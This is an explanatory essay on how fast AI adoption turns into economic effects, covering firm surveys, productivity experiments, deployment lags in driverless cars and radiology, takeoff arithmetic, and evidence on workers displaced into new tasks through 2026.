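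The J-curve can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of American productivity in 2017 would be 15.9% higher if the unrecorded investments that accompanied computers and software were counted. If firms are now making similar investments in AI, official figures understate what they have achieved. But a disappointing technology would also produce weak figures in its first years, so weak figures alone are no evidence that a boom is coming. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, a commentary for Fortune, Messer (2026) expects the gains to appear only when companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building with it, much as factory owners had to do more than save fuel.

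### How many organisations use AI, and how much

Estimates of AI use in business range from less than a fifth of firms to more than four fifths. The official American figure comes from a Census Bureau survey run every two weeks. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services", which many managers may have taken to exclude drafting emails. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the survey to calculate that AI use, weighted by employment, had slipped to 11%. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 17 to 20% of firms between December 2025 and May 2026. Most of the increase came from the new wording.

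Other surveys question different groups. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners who had completed the bank's training programme and are probably keener on new methods than most owners.

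| Question | Who answered | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the firm use AI in any function? | About 117,000 US firms | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighted by employment | The same firms | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Does the firm actively use AI? | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms, four countries | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
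| Does the business use AI? | 2,473 US small-business owners | August 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |
| Has the business fully integrated AI? | The same owners | August 2026 | 15% | The Tribune |
| Has AI affected productivity or employment over three years? | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms, four countries | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | About 90% say no | Yotzov and colleagues |

Large firms use AI more than small ones, so weighting by employment nearly doubles the official figure. Only about 10% of the firms in the Census sample responded, which could bias the result in either direction. The biggest difference is between any use and heavy use. A firm counts as a user even if one employee uses AI for a single task, such as rewriting a brochure. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not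 to replace tasks or create new ones.

Measures of how intensively people use AI are much lower. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. American workers averaged about 1.8 hours, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Spending is uneven. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of American businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July 2026. That was over 600 times as much as the typical company, which therefore spent at most about $12 per employee.

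Hours of use are also becoming a worse guide to how much work AI does. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that the median conversation to produce a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office versions of its AI, Claude. For the same task, the median session in Claude Code, which lets the AI work on its own for longer, needed one instruction. An employee who delegates a day's work in two minutes would add almost nothing to the average hours of use.

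Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage in May and June. Of these users, 86% said AI made them faster and 69% said it improved their work. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than newcomers did, often because the work depended on judgement and knowledge of the situation. The respondents were enthusiasts, though, and about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

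### From faster tasks to more output

Field experiments have found larger gains than company surveys. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2026) combines three experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The experiments began in 2022 and 2023, when the tools were far weaker than they are now. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. They found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%.

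In one experiment, AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks in software they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. The group was small and the tools are now old, but the result is a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers didn't want to do some of their tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

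A rough calculation shows why gains of this size hardly show up in a firm's results. If people use AI for 1.8 hours of a 40-hour week and get 26% more done in that time, their total output rises by 1.2%. Spread over three years, that is 0.4% a year. A repeat of the executive survey in summer 2026, with nearly 9,000 respondents in seven countries, put AI's contribution so far at 0.2% a year. The same executives expected 0.6% a year over the next three years.

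Some of the gain also disappears before it reaches the customer. Faster programming doesn't produce faster releases if the extra code waits for review. Poor AI work can create more work for colleagues. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American workers for Harvard Business Review, 40% said that in the past month they had received AI-made material that was too thin to be useful. They spent almost two hours on average dealing with each case. The survey didn't measure how much time the senders saved, so the net effect could still be positive.

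In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on productivity across the American economy was still small in mid-2026, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, which includes software, has grown much faster than usual since the arrival of generative AI, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

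Investors expect far larger gains from AI than firms have so far reported. Economists at Berkeley and the London School of Economics compared how the share prices of companies with many and few programmers responded to news about AI. Mukherjee writes in *The AI productivity boom has begun* that by the end of 2025 investors had priced in the equivalent of a permanent 32.6% rise in programmers' productivity. The economists estimate that this would raise GDP by 3.6%, according to Innovation Post's *L'effetto insospettabile*. These figures include gains investors expect from tools that don't exist yet, and investors may be wrong.

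Economists' forecasts depend on the deployment lag too. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast was very different from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's that year because they put different numbers into the same formula. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. If firms used AI for all the tasks it could affect, the gain would be 2.9%.

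### Driverless cars

In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and California let it charge for them at any hour throughout San Francisco in August 2023. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), up from 250,000 in April 2025. If weekly rides doubled every year and a half, a hundredfold increase would take ten years.

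Testing took so long partly because serious crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Crashes with injuries are more common, so evidence about them builds up sooner. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers.

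Despite this record, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt, but it paused freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

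Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. While a regulator can take one reckless human driver off the road and leave the others alone, a software fault could put Waymo's whole fleet out of service, even if the cars drive well on average. One correction can also improve every car at once, and better AI should help the cars handle closed roads. But Waymo would still need cars, charging stations and depots in each new city.

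### Radiology

In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiology seemed ideal for AI because its images were digital, its questions were clear and there were millions of past cases. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025.

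Many of the models answer only one question about one kind of scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover what a radiologist reads. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals that didn't supply the training images, so each hospital has to test them itself. Most models are approved only to assist a doctor, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone.

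Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In one study that Mousa cites, it took up 36% of radiologists' time, and the rest went on things like talking to patients and other doctors and supervising examinations. By Amdahl's law, making that 36% instantaneous would let radiologists work at most 1.6 times as fast.

AI has done well where researchers have tested it thoroughly. The MASAI trial in Sweden enrolled more than 100,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. AI sorted their mammograms by risk, so that most needed one radiologist instead of the usual two, which cut the reading work by 44%. But the researchers also needed two years of follow-up to learn whether the new method missed cancers that would appear before the next screening. They published the favourable results in early 2026, when the AI in the trial was about five years old. More general AI could replace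 dozens of narrow models and cope better with unfamiliar scanners, but it would not shorten a two-year follow-up.

### Whether AI can install itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, their adoption by people and firms, and the reorganisation of work around them. They expect the last stage to take decades, because people and institutions can change only so fast. Caution slows adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that hundreds of American hospitals used. When researchers tested it independently, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

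Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a much shorter lag in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI that works like a "drop-in remote worker", which a company would give an account and let read internal documents, join calls and ask questions like a new colleague. Companies already know how to take on staff, so they would need little new software and no reorganisation at first. Such an AI could also do much of the remaining setup work, such as cleaning data and documenting how a department operates.

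When factories electrified, replacing a steam engine with an electric motor was quick, but most of the benefit came from rebuilding the factory. An AI that fits neatly into an existing job might similarly bring modest gains until firms redesign their work. But cheaper power could never save much by itself, because power was only a few per cent of a typical factory's costs, whereas pay is the largest cost in many offices. An AI that did the same office jobs for a tenth of the price would therefore change the economy even before firms redesigned their work.

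Better AI also gives firms a stronger reason to hurry. A company can ignore a tool that saves its rivals 1% of their costs, but probably not one that halves them. New companies can start with AI workers and skip the reorganisation, although they need time to win customers. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms already use AI more.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain what has happened so far better than Aschenbrenner does. In KPMG's survey of 400 chief executives, only 9% called current AI transformational for their organisation, although nearly four in five treat AI spending as a top priority. But this evidence is mostly about AI as an assistant, and Aschenbrenner's argument is about AI that needs little help. They disagree mainly about how much of the lag is work that a capable AI can do, and how much is waiting for evidence, permission and trust. Work accounts for most of the lag with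 the wholesaler's invoices, while waiting accounted for most of it in Sweden's breast screening.

### Capabilities ahead of their effects

AI companies have few of these delays. Their staff have access to new models before anyone else, know what the models are good at, and can test most AI-written code automatically. Their experiments don't need a regulator's approval, and a failed one wastes computing time but doesn't injure a patient. This is why AI could take on a large part of Anthropic's research work while the typical American company was still spending about $12 per employee on AI.

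Economy-wide productivity figures would be a poor warning that AI research was speeding itself up, because they would barely change while this was happening.

The wider effects could still arrive quickly, depending on how the lag changes between the first tasks and the last:

impact takeoff = capabilities takeoff + lag for the last tasks − lag for the first tasks

Davidson's guesses of about 3 years for capabilities and 10 for actual use imply that organisations take about 7 years longer to adopt AI for the last tasks than for the first. That makes sense if the last tasks are mostly in places like hospitals. But the lag could shrink as AI improves. If it fell from 6 years for the first tasks to 4 for the last, with the same 3-year capabilities takeoff, organisations would pass the 20% mark in the sixth year and finish in the seventh, so the impact takeoff would last only a year. Aschenbrenner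 expects something like this, because firms might still be installing earlier systems when AI workers that need no installation become available. A takeoff that fast would also require enough chips to run all those workers at once.

A long lag in adoption could also slow the growth of AI capabilities by reducing the money available for chips. Mint reported in late 2025 that large technology companies were on course to spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. JPMorgan Chase estimated that they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to make this worthwhile, compared with about $50 billion at the time. Consumers would probably provide only a small part of that revenue. If other businesses took ten years to find good uses for AI, investors might stop paying for larger training runs well before then.

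## Moving workers to the tasks that AI cannot do

When an organisation automates work with AI, the people who did it can do something else, and part of the gain from automation depends on whether they do. If AI takes over an insurer's claims processing and the former claims staff become carers, the economy gets more care as well as processed claims, which it wouldn't if they stayed unemployed.

### What idle workers would cost

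Suppose AI takes over 20% of tasks in the simple production function, with ρ at −0.5. Davidson calculates that if the freed workers move immediately to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1.25 units of work instead of 1, and output rises from 1 to between 1.25 and 1.95.

If the freed workers stay idle, each remaining task still gets one unit. An AI that only matches the people it replaced leaves output at 1. With unlimited AI work, the automated tasks drop out of the sum and output rises to

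0.8^(1/ρ) = 0.8^(−2) = 1.56

At both ends of the range, output is 1.25 times higher if the workers move. If AI automates a share x of tasks, the factor is 1/(1 − x), so movement matters more as automation advances.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they move at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 1.56 times | 1.25 to 1.95 times |
| 50% | 1 to 4 times | 2 to 8 times |
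| 75% | 1 to 16 times | 4 to 64 times |
| 95% | 1 to 400 times | 20 to 8,000 times |

Idle workers alone would not prevent very fast growth. With enough work done by AI, output could rise 400-fold even if 95% of the workforce never found another job.

The people who stayed idle would bear most of the loss. If AI work were so plentiful that it cost almost nothing, nearly all income would go to the people doing the tasks AI cannot do. Output per person doing those tasks is the same whether the whole workforce moves and shares 1.95 or nobody moves and 80% of the workforce shares 1.56. An idle worker could therefore almost double their old pay by moving, so if many people stayed idle anyway, something other than low pay would have to be stopping them.

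Davidson's model assumes that workers move to new tasks immediately, which he accepts is unrealistic. The number of people between jobs depends on how fast AI takes over tasks and how long each move takes. Suppose AI takes over the last 80% of tasks at an even pace over ten years, and workers spread themselves evenly over whatever remains. At first, AI takes 8 of the remaining 80 percentage points each year, so a tenth of workers have to move each year. Halfway through, 40 points remain, so a fifth have to move each year. In a three-year takeoff, the yearly rate would be a third of workers at first and two thirds halfway through.

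If a share d of the people in work has to move each year and a move takes T years, the share of the workforce that is idle at any time settles at about

dT / (1 + dT)

If each move takes a year, this comes to 9% early in the ten-year takeoff and 17% halfway through. In the three-year takeoff, it comes to 25% early on and 40% halfway through. Some people would have to move several times, because AI would soon take over the tasks they had moved to.

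### Whole jobs and parts of jobs

Those shares are high because the calculation assumes that every automated task is somebody's whole job. Suppose an office has five clerks. If AI takes over all of one clerk's work, that clerk has to find other work. If it takes over a fifth of each clerk's work, all five can keep their jobs and spend the extra day a week on their other tasks. The second case seems to be more common. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of them in very few.

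If AI does a fifth of the work of a firm's five clerks almost for free, the firm will keep all five only if it can sell 25% more. The cost of each unit falls by about 20%. If the firm passes this saving on, customers might well buy 25% more software, since companies have long lists of programs they would like but can't afford. They are unlikely to file 25% more tax returns, so an accounting firm would probably need only four clerks.

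In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect far more people to change tasks than to change jobs. More than 70% of American workers could spend over 15% of their working time on new tasks. About 11 million people in declining occupations may have to find different jobs over the next decade, but the estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million depending on how fast firms automate and how demand for labour responds.

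Moving 11 million people in ten years means moving about 0.7% of American workers a year. Ramírez and colleagues think this may already require the largest and most sustained workforce transformation in US history. If AI took over whole jobs during a ten-year takeoff, 14 times as many people would have to move each year, even at the start.

### What slows the move

The jobs that grow need different skills from the jobs that disappear. McKinsey projects that the decline will be mainly in office support, sales and transport, and that much of the growth will be in health care, construction and management. Only one in seven of the 11 million workers could move with little or no retraining. Almost half would have what Ramírez and colleagues call an "unpaved pathway".

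Licences and certificates add to the delay, because about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential. A bookkeeper who would make a good nurse still needs a nursing degree, which takes two to four years. In a three-year takeoff, someone who retrained for another office job might qualify just as AI became able to do it.

Many people can't easily move to where the jobs are, because they own a house, have a partner with a job or look after a parent. Finding a job takes time even for people with the right skills. New jobs often pay less at first, so people wait for one similar to their old job.

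AI could shorten some of these steps. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, agents with an AI assistant performed as well after two months as agents without one after more than six. If AI can help new carers or electricians as much, people could become useful in a new occupation much sooner. But rules usually require an electrician's apprenticeship to last four or five years, and better teaching won't shorten it unless the licensing authority agrees.

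### What happened to displaced workers in the past

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan measured the cost of losing a long-held job in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). They used Pennsylvania earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s to compare people who had left shrinking firms with people who had kept their jobs. Everyone in the study had worked for the same employer for at least six years. Years later, those who had lost their jobs still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have. The losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms.

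If everyone whose job AI takes over finds another one but is 25% less productive in it, output in the example with 20% of tasks automated would rise by a factor of 1.19 to 1.86, instead of 1.25 to 1.95. This permanent loss reduces output much less than idleness does. The real loss may be smaller, because long-serving workers are often paid partly for their seniority rather than their productivity. Pennsylvania's heavy industry was also in a deep slump, which probably made the losses larger than they would be in a growing economy.

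The surge in imports from China shows how long a whole district can take to recover. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States, only some of which made goods that China was starting to export. They used China's exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand. Competition from China explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

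*The China Shock* (2016) reported that wages and employment in the areas affected by Chinese imports stayed low for at least a decade, although standard economic theory suggested that workers would move to other industries or towns. Later work by the same three economists followed these areas to 2019 and still found the effects, even though import competition had levelled off around 2010. Office jobs are less concentrated in small towns with one main industry, so people who lose them to AI may have more alternatives nearby. But AI would reach every city at about the same time, whereas a factory worker in the 2000s could move somewhere that Chinese imports hadn't affected.

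Automating telephone switchboards is a closer parallel to AI, because a machine took over nearly everything the operators did. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the American telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2024) studies the effects by comparing cities that switched at different times. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women, and most of those jobs disappeared. The next generation of young women was just as likely to be in work, mainly because clerical and service jobs grew. But ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

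An economy can adjust well over a generation even if many of the people who lost their jobs never fully recover. But during a three-year takeoff, only about three years' worth of school leavers and graduates would enter the workforce, so most of the movement into new work would have to come from people who already had an occupation.

### Whether retraining works

Trials of retraining have had mixed results. In an experiment with about 35,000 job seekers in 28 parts of the United States, Fortson and colleagues (2017) found that personal help from employment staff raised earnings over the first 30 months, but access to government-funded training didn't.

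Programmes that train people for particular jobs in growing industries have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34%. But these programmes chose their participants carefully and served people on low wages who had little to lose by changing occupation, so the results may not apply to, for example, a 50-year-old former insurance manager.

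Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) studies people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. An American programme offered them retraining and longer unemployment benefits if an official approved their case, and some officials were much more lenient than others. Hyman could therefore compare similar workers who were accepted or rejected largely by luck. Using records on 300,000 workers, he found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years. The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the end of that period, even though the economy was changing far more slowly than it would in a takeoff.

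### AI and employment by late 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that were in ADP's records throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by 6%. It rose by 4% even in the fifth of occupations with the most such tasks.

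Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, a gap that had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

These figures also give a rough indication of whether young people moved to less exposed work. The exposed occupations employed 57% of this age group in 2022, so their decline cut the group's total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in the other occupations added back about 4 points. But employment in those occupations grew by 5 to 16% in every age group, and not noticeably faster among the young. It probably would have grown faster among the young if many of them had gone into those occupations instead of programming or customer service. Some may have taken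 jobs in shops and restaurants, which are under-represented in the data, or stayed in education.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a similar pattern across office work. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

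The figure of 1.5 million depends heavily on the assumed path. If the old trend overstated growth by half a percentage point a year after 2019, that would explain more than a million of the missing jobs. The report also found that entry-level jobs made up a smaller share of advertisements than usual in industries that use AI widely. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill, which has made advertisements a less reliable guide.

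In October 2026, Banque de France's *Generative AI* reported that in France, too, permanent hiring of young people had fallen further in occupations where AI can do or assist with more of the work. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap was nearly 21 percentage points in this age group but less than 4 among people over 50. Permanent hires of young software developers and computer engineers fell by 42%.

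Statistics Canada found almost the opposite. Hiring of people aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs where AI might replace people, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. An earlier study by the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew through the end of 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI.

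| Country and age group | Measure | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22 to 25 | Employment, Nov 2022 to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France, 21 to 29 | Permanent hires, Nov 2022 to Mar 2026 | Down 28% | Down 8% |
| Canada, 15 to 29 | Hiring rate, six months to Nov 2022 and six months to Aug 2026 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

### Why the results conflict

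The studies disagree partly because they cover different workers. The Canadian figures include teenagers and students with part-time jobs in shops and cafés, which have little exposure to AI. If those jobs became scarce for reasons other than AI, hiring in the less exposed group would fall. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of both Canadian studies, mentions American tariffs and large swings in immigration as possible causes. The American figures for young workers cover only full-time employees aged 22 to 25, and ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that national surveys show a smaller gap, mainly because of differences in education, health care and public administration.

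The choice of measure matters too. Statistics Canada looked at hiring rates, while the Bank of Canada looked at how easily unemployed people found work. The bank found that people in highly exposed occupations had more difficulty finding work than before, relative to others, but were no more likely to lose or leave a job. Both institutions used labour force surveys, but the bank measured changes since 2019 rather than since late 2022.

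Interest rates also rose sharply after 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. In Canada, the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the American findings when those findings first came out. That explanation has become weaker, because the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked and hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

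Differences in education make AI's effect on employment harder to measure. In the main comparison, employment of young people in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the relative fall is 9 points and no longer clearly different from zero. Graduates' jobs may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is particularly good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so allowing for education may also remove part of AI's real effect.

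AI probably explains some of the decline in young people's employment in the United States and France, though nobody can yet say how much. The decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than mostly as an aid, a pattern that interest rates wouldn't produce. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms still use it so little.

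### Fewer hires instead of dismissals

In almost all these studies, employers have mainly responded by hiring less, and dismissals have not generally risen. In the American data, young people in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs. In France, the number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23% among young people in the most exposed occupations, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*. French law makes dismissals difficult, which gives firms another reason to shrink by not replacing people who leave. However, a study of California that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

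Shrinking an occupation by not replacing people who leave is gentle but slow. If 10% of its workers leave each year, the occupation takes about six and a half years to halve. People also become less willing to leave when there are few openings elsewhere. If the departure rate fell by 23%, as it did in France, halving the occupation would take more than eight and a half years.

At that speed, firms in a three-year takeoff would have to either dismiss people on a large scale or keep paying many of them for work that AI could do. Firms have not faced that choice so far, so the evidence from 2026 is a weak guide to how well people would move if AI took over a large share of jobs at once. It does show that young people can have trouble even at the present slow pace, although they should be among the easiest to move because most have not spent years in one occupation.

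### Physical work and robots

If AI takes over most office work before robots can take over most physical work, people will have to move to jobs such as nursing, building and repairs. Some of these jobs are already short of workers. KESQ's *As college graduates fret over finding jobs, a record shortage of workers* (2026) reports a Georgetown University forecast that more than 18 million American workers with a college education will retire between 2024 and 2032, while fewer than 14 million will join the workforce. Georgetown expects a shortage of 4.6 million workers, and the data company Lightcast expects 6 million.

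Filling even 6 million vacancies would employ only about 4% of American workers, and AI may learn to do some of that work. But the number of physical jobs can grow, because people in a much richer economy would pay for more care, better houses and smaller school classes. The limits are again how long it takes to train for such work and how many people would be willing and able to do it.

Robots would eventually compete for these jobs as well. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and 4.7 million in use worldwide. Most are arms that are bolted to a factory floor and repeat a few movements, so they couldn't replace a plumber or a nurse. Manufacturers would have to make a different kind of robot in far larger numbers.

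Suppose robot makers started at 542,000 capable robots a year and doubled their output annually. They would need more than seven years to match the 90 million or so vehicles that the world makes each year. After ten years they would have made about 550 million robots. If each robot could work two shifts and so replace two people, together they could do the work of about a third of the world's 3.6 billion workers. At this rate, people would keep most physical work for years after a short cognitive takeoff. That period would be much shorter if AI designed robot factories that could copy themselves within a year, as Davidson expects.

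### Whether slow movement delays AI itself

AI developers employ few people compared with the whole economy, and they rarely need to retrain anyone when AI becomes able to write code. A researcher who no longer programs can plan experiments or check results instead. Davidson thinks AI might take over all of a truck driver's job, but he doesn't expect it to take over one occupation within AI research and not the others. He therefore expects the slow movement of workers between tasks to matter more for the general economy than for AI research, and to have little effect on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

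A smaller economy would also buy fewer chips, but this effect is modest. In the example with 20% of tasks automated, output is a fifth lower if the freed workers stay idle. If spending on chips were also a fifth lower, the world would have up to a fifth less new computing power. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the industry would make up that difference in about three months.

A shortage of skilled workers could cause a longer delay where AI needs new buildings and factories. Matt Walsh, who runs a recruiting firm in Phoenix, told KESQ that unemployment in specialties such as semiconductor production is "probably negative 20%". Data centres need electricians and fabs need technicians, and recently laid-off office workers cannot do either job. Higher pay can attract electricians from house-building to data centres within weeks, but training new ones takes years, so in a short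 takeoff the industry would mostly have to rely on existing electricians.

The main harm from workers moving slowly to new jobs would be that people benefit less from AI. Patients would wait for care that former office workers could have helped to provide, and families would lose income while the economy grew.

### When there is nothing left to move to

As AI takes over the last tasks, moving workers stops speeding up growth. By then human work no longer limits output, so more of it adds very little.

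People might still have jobs if computing power is scarce, because it can then make sense to use AI where it has the biggest advantage and leave other tasks to people. But the cost of AI would limit their pay. If an AI could do an hour of a lawyer's work for $2, few clients would pay a human lawyer much more for the same work. People would earn more only where customers prefer a person, as they may in childcare, religion or live music, or where the law requires one.

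Governments would then have to decide how everyone else gets an income. Irwin and Brown describe an essay in which Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, argues that full employment should come before cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. While those fields still need people, such a policy would also speed up the move out of office work. Once they no longer do, it would share income and give people something useful to do, but it would no longer affect how fast the economy grew.
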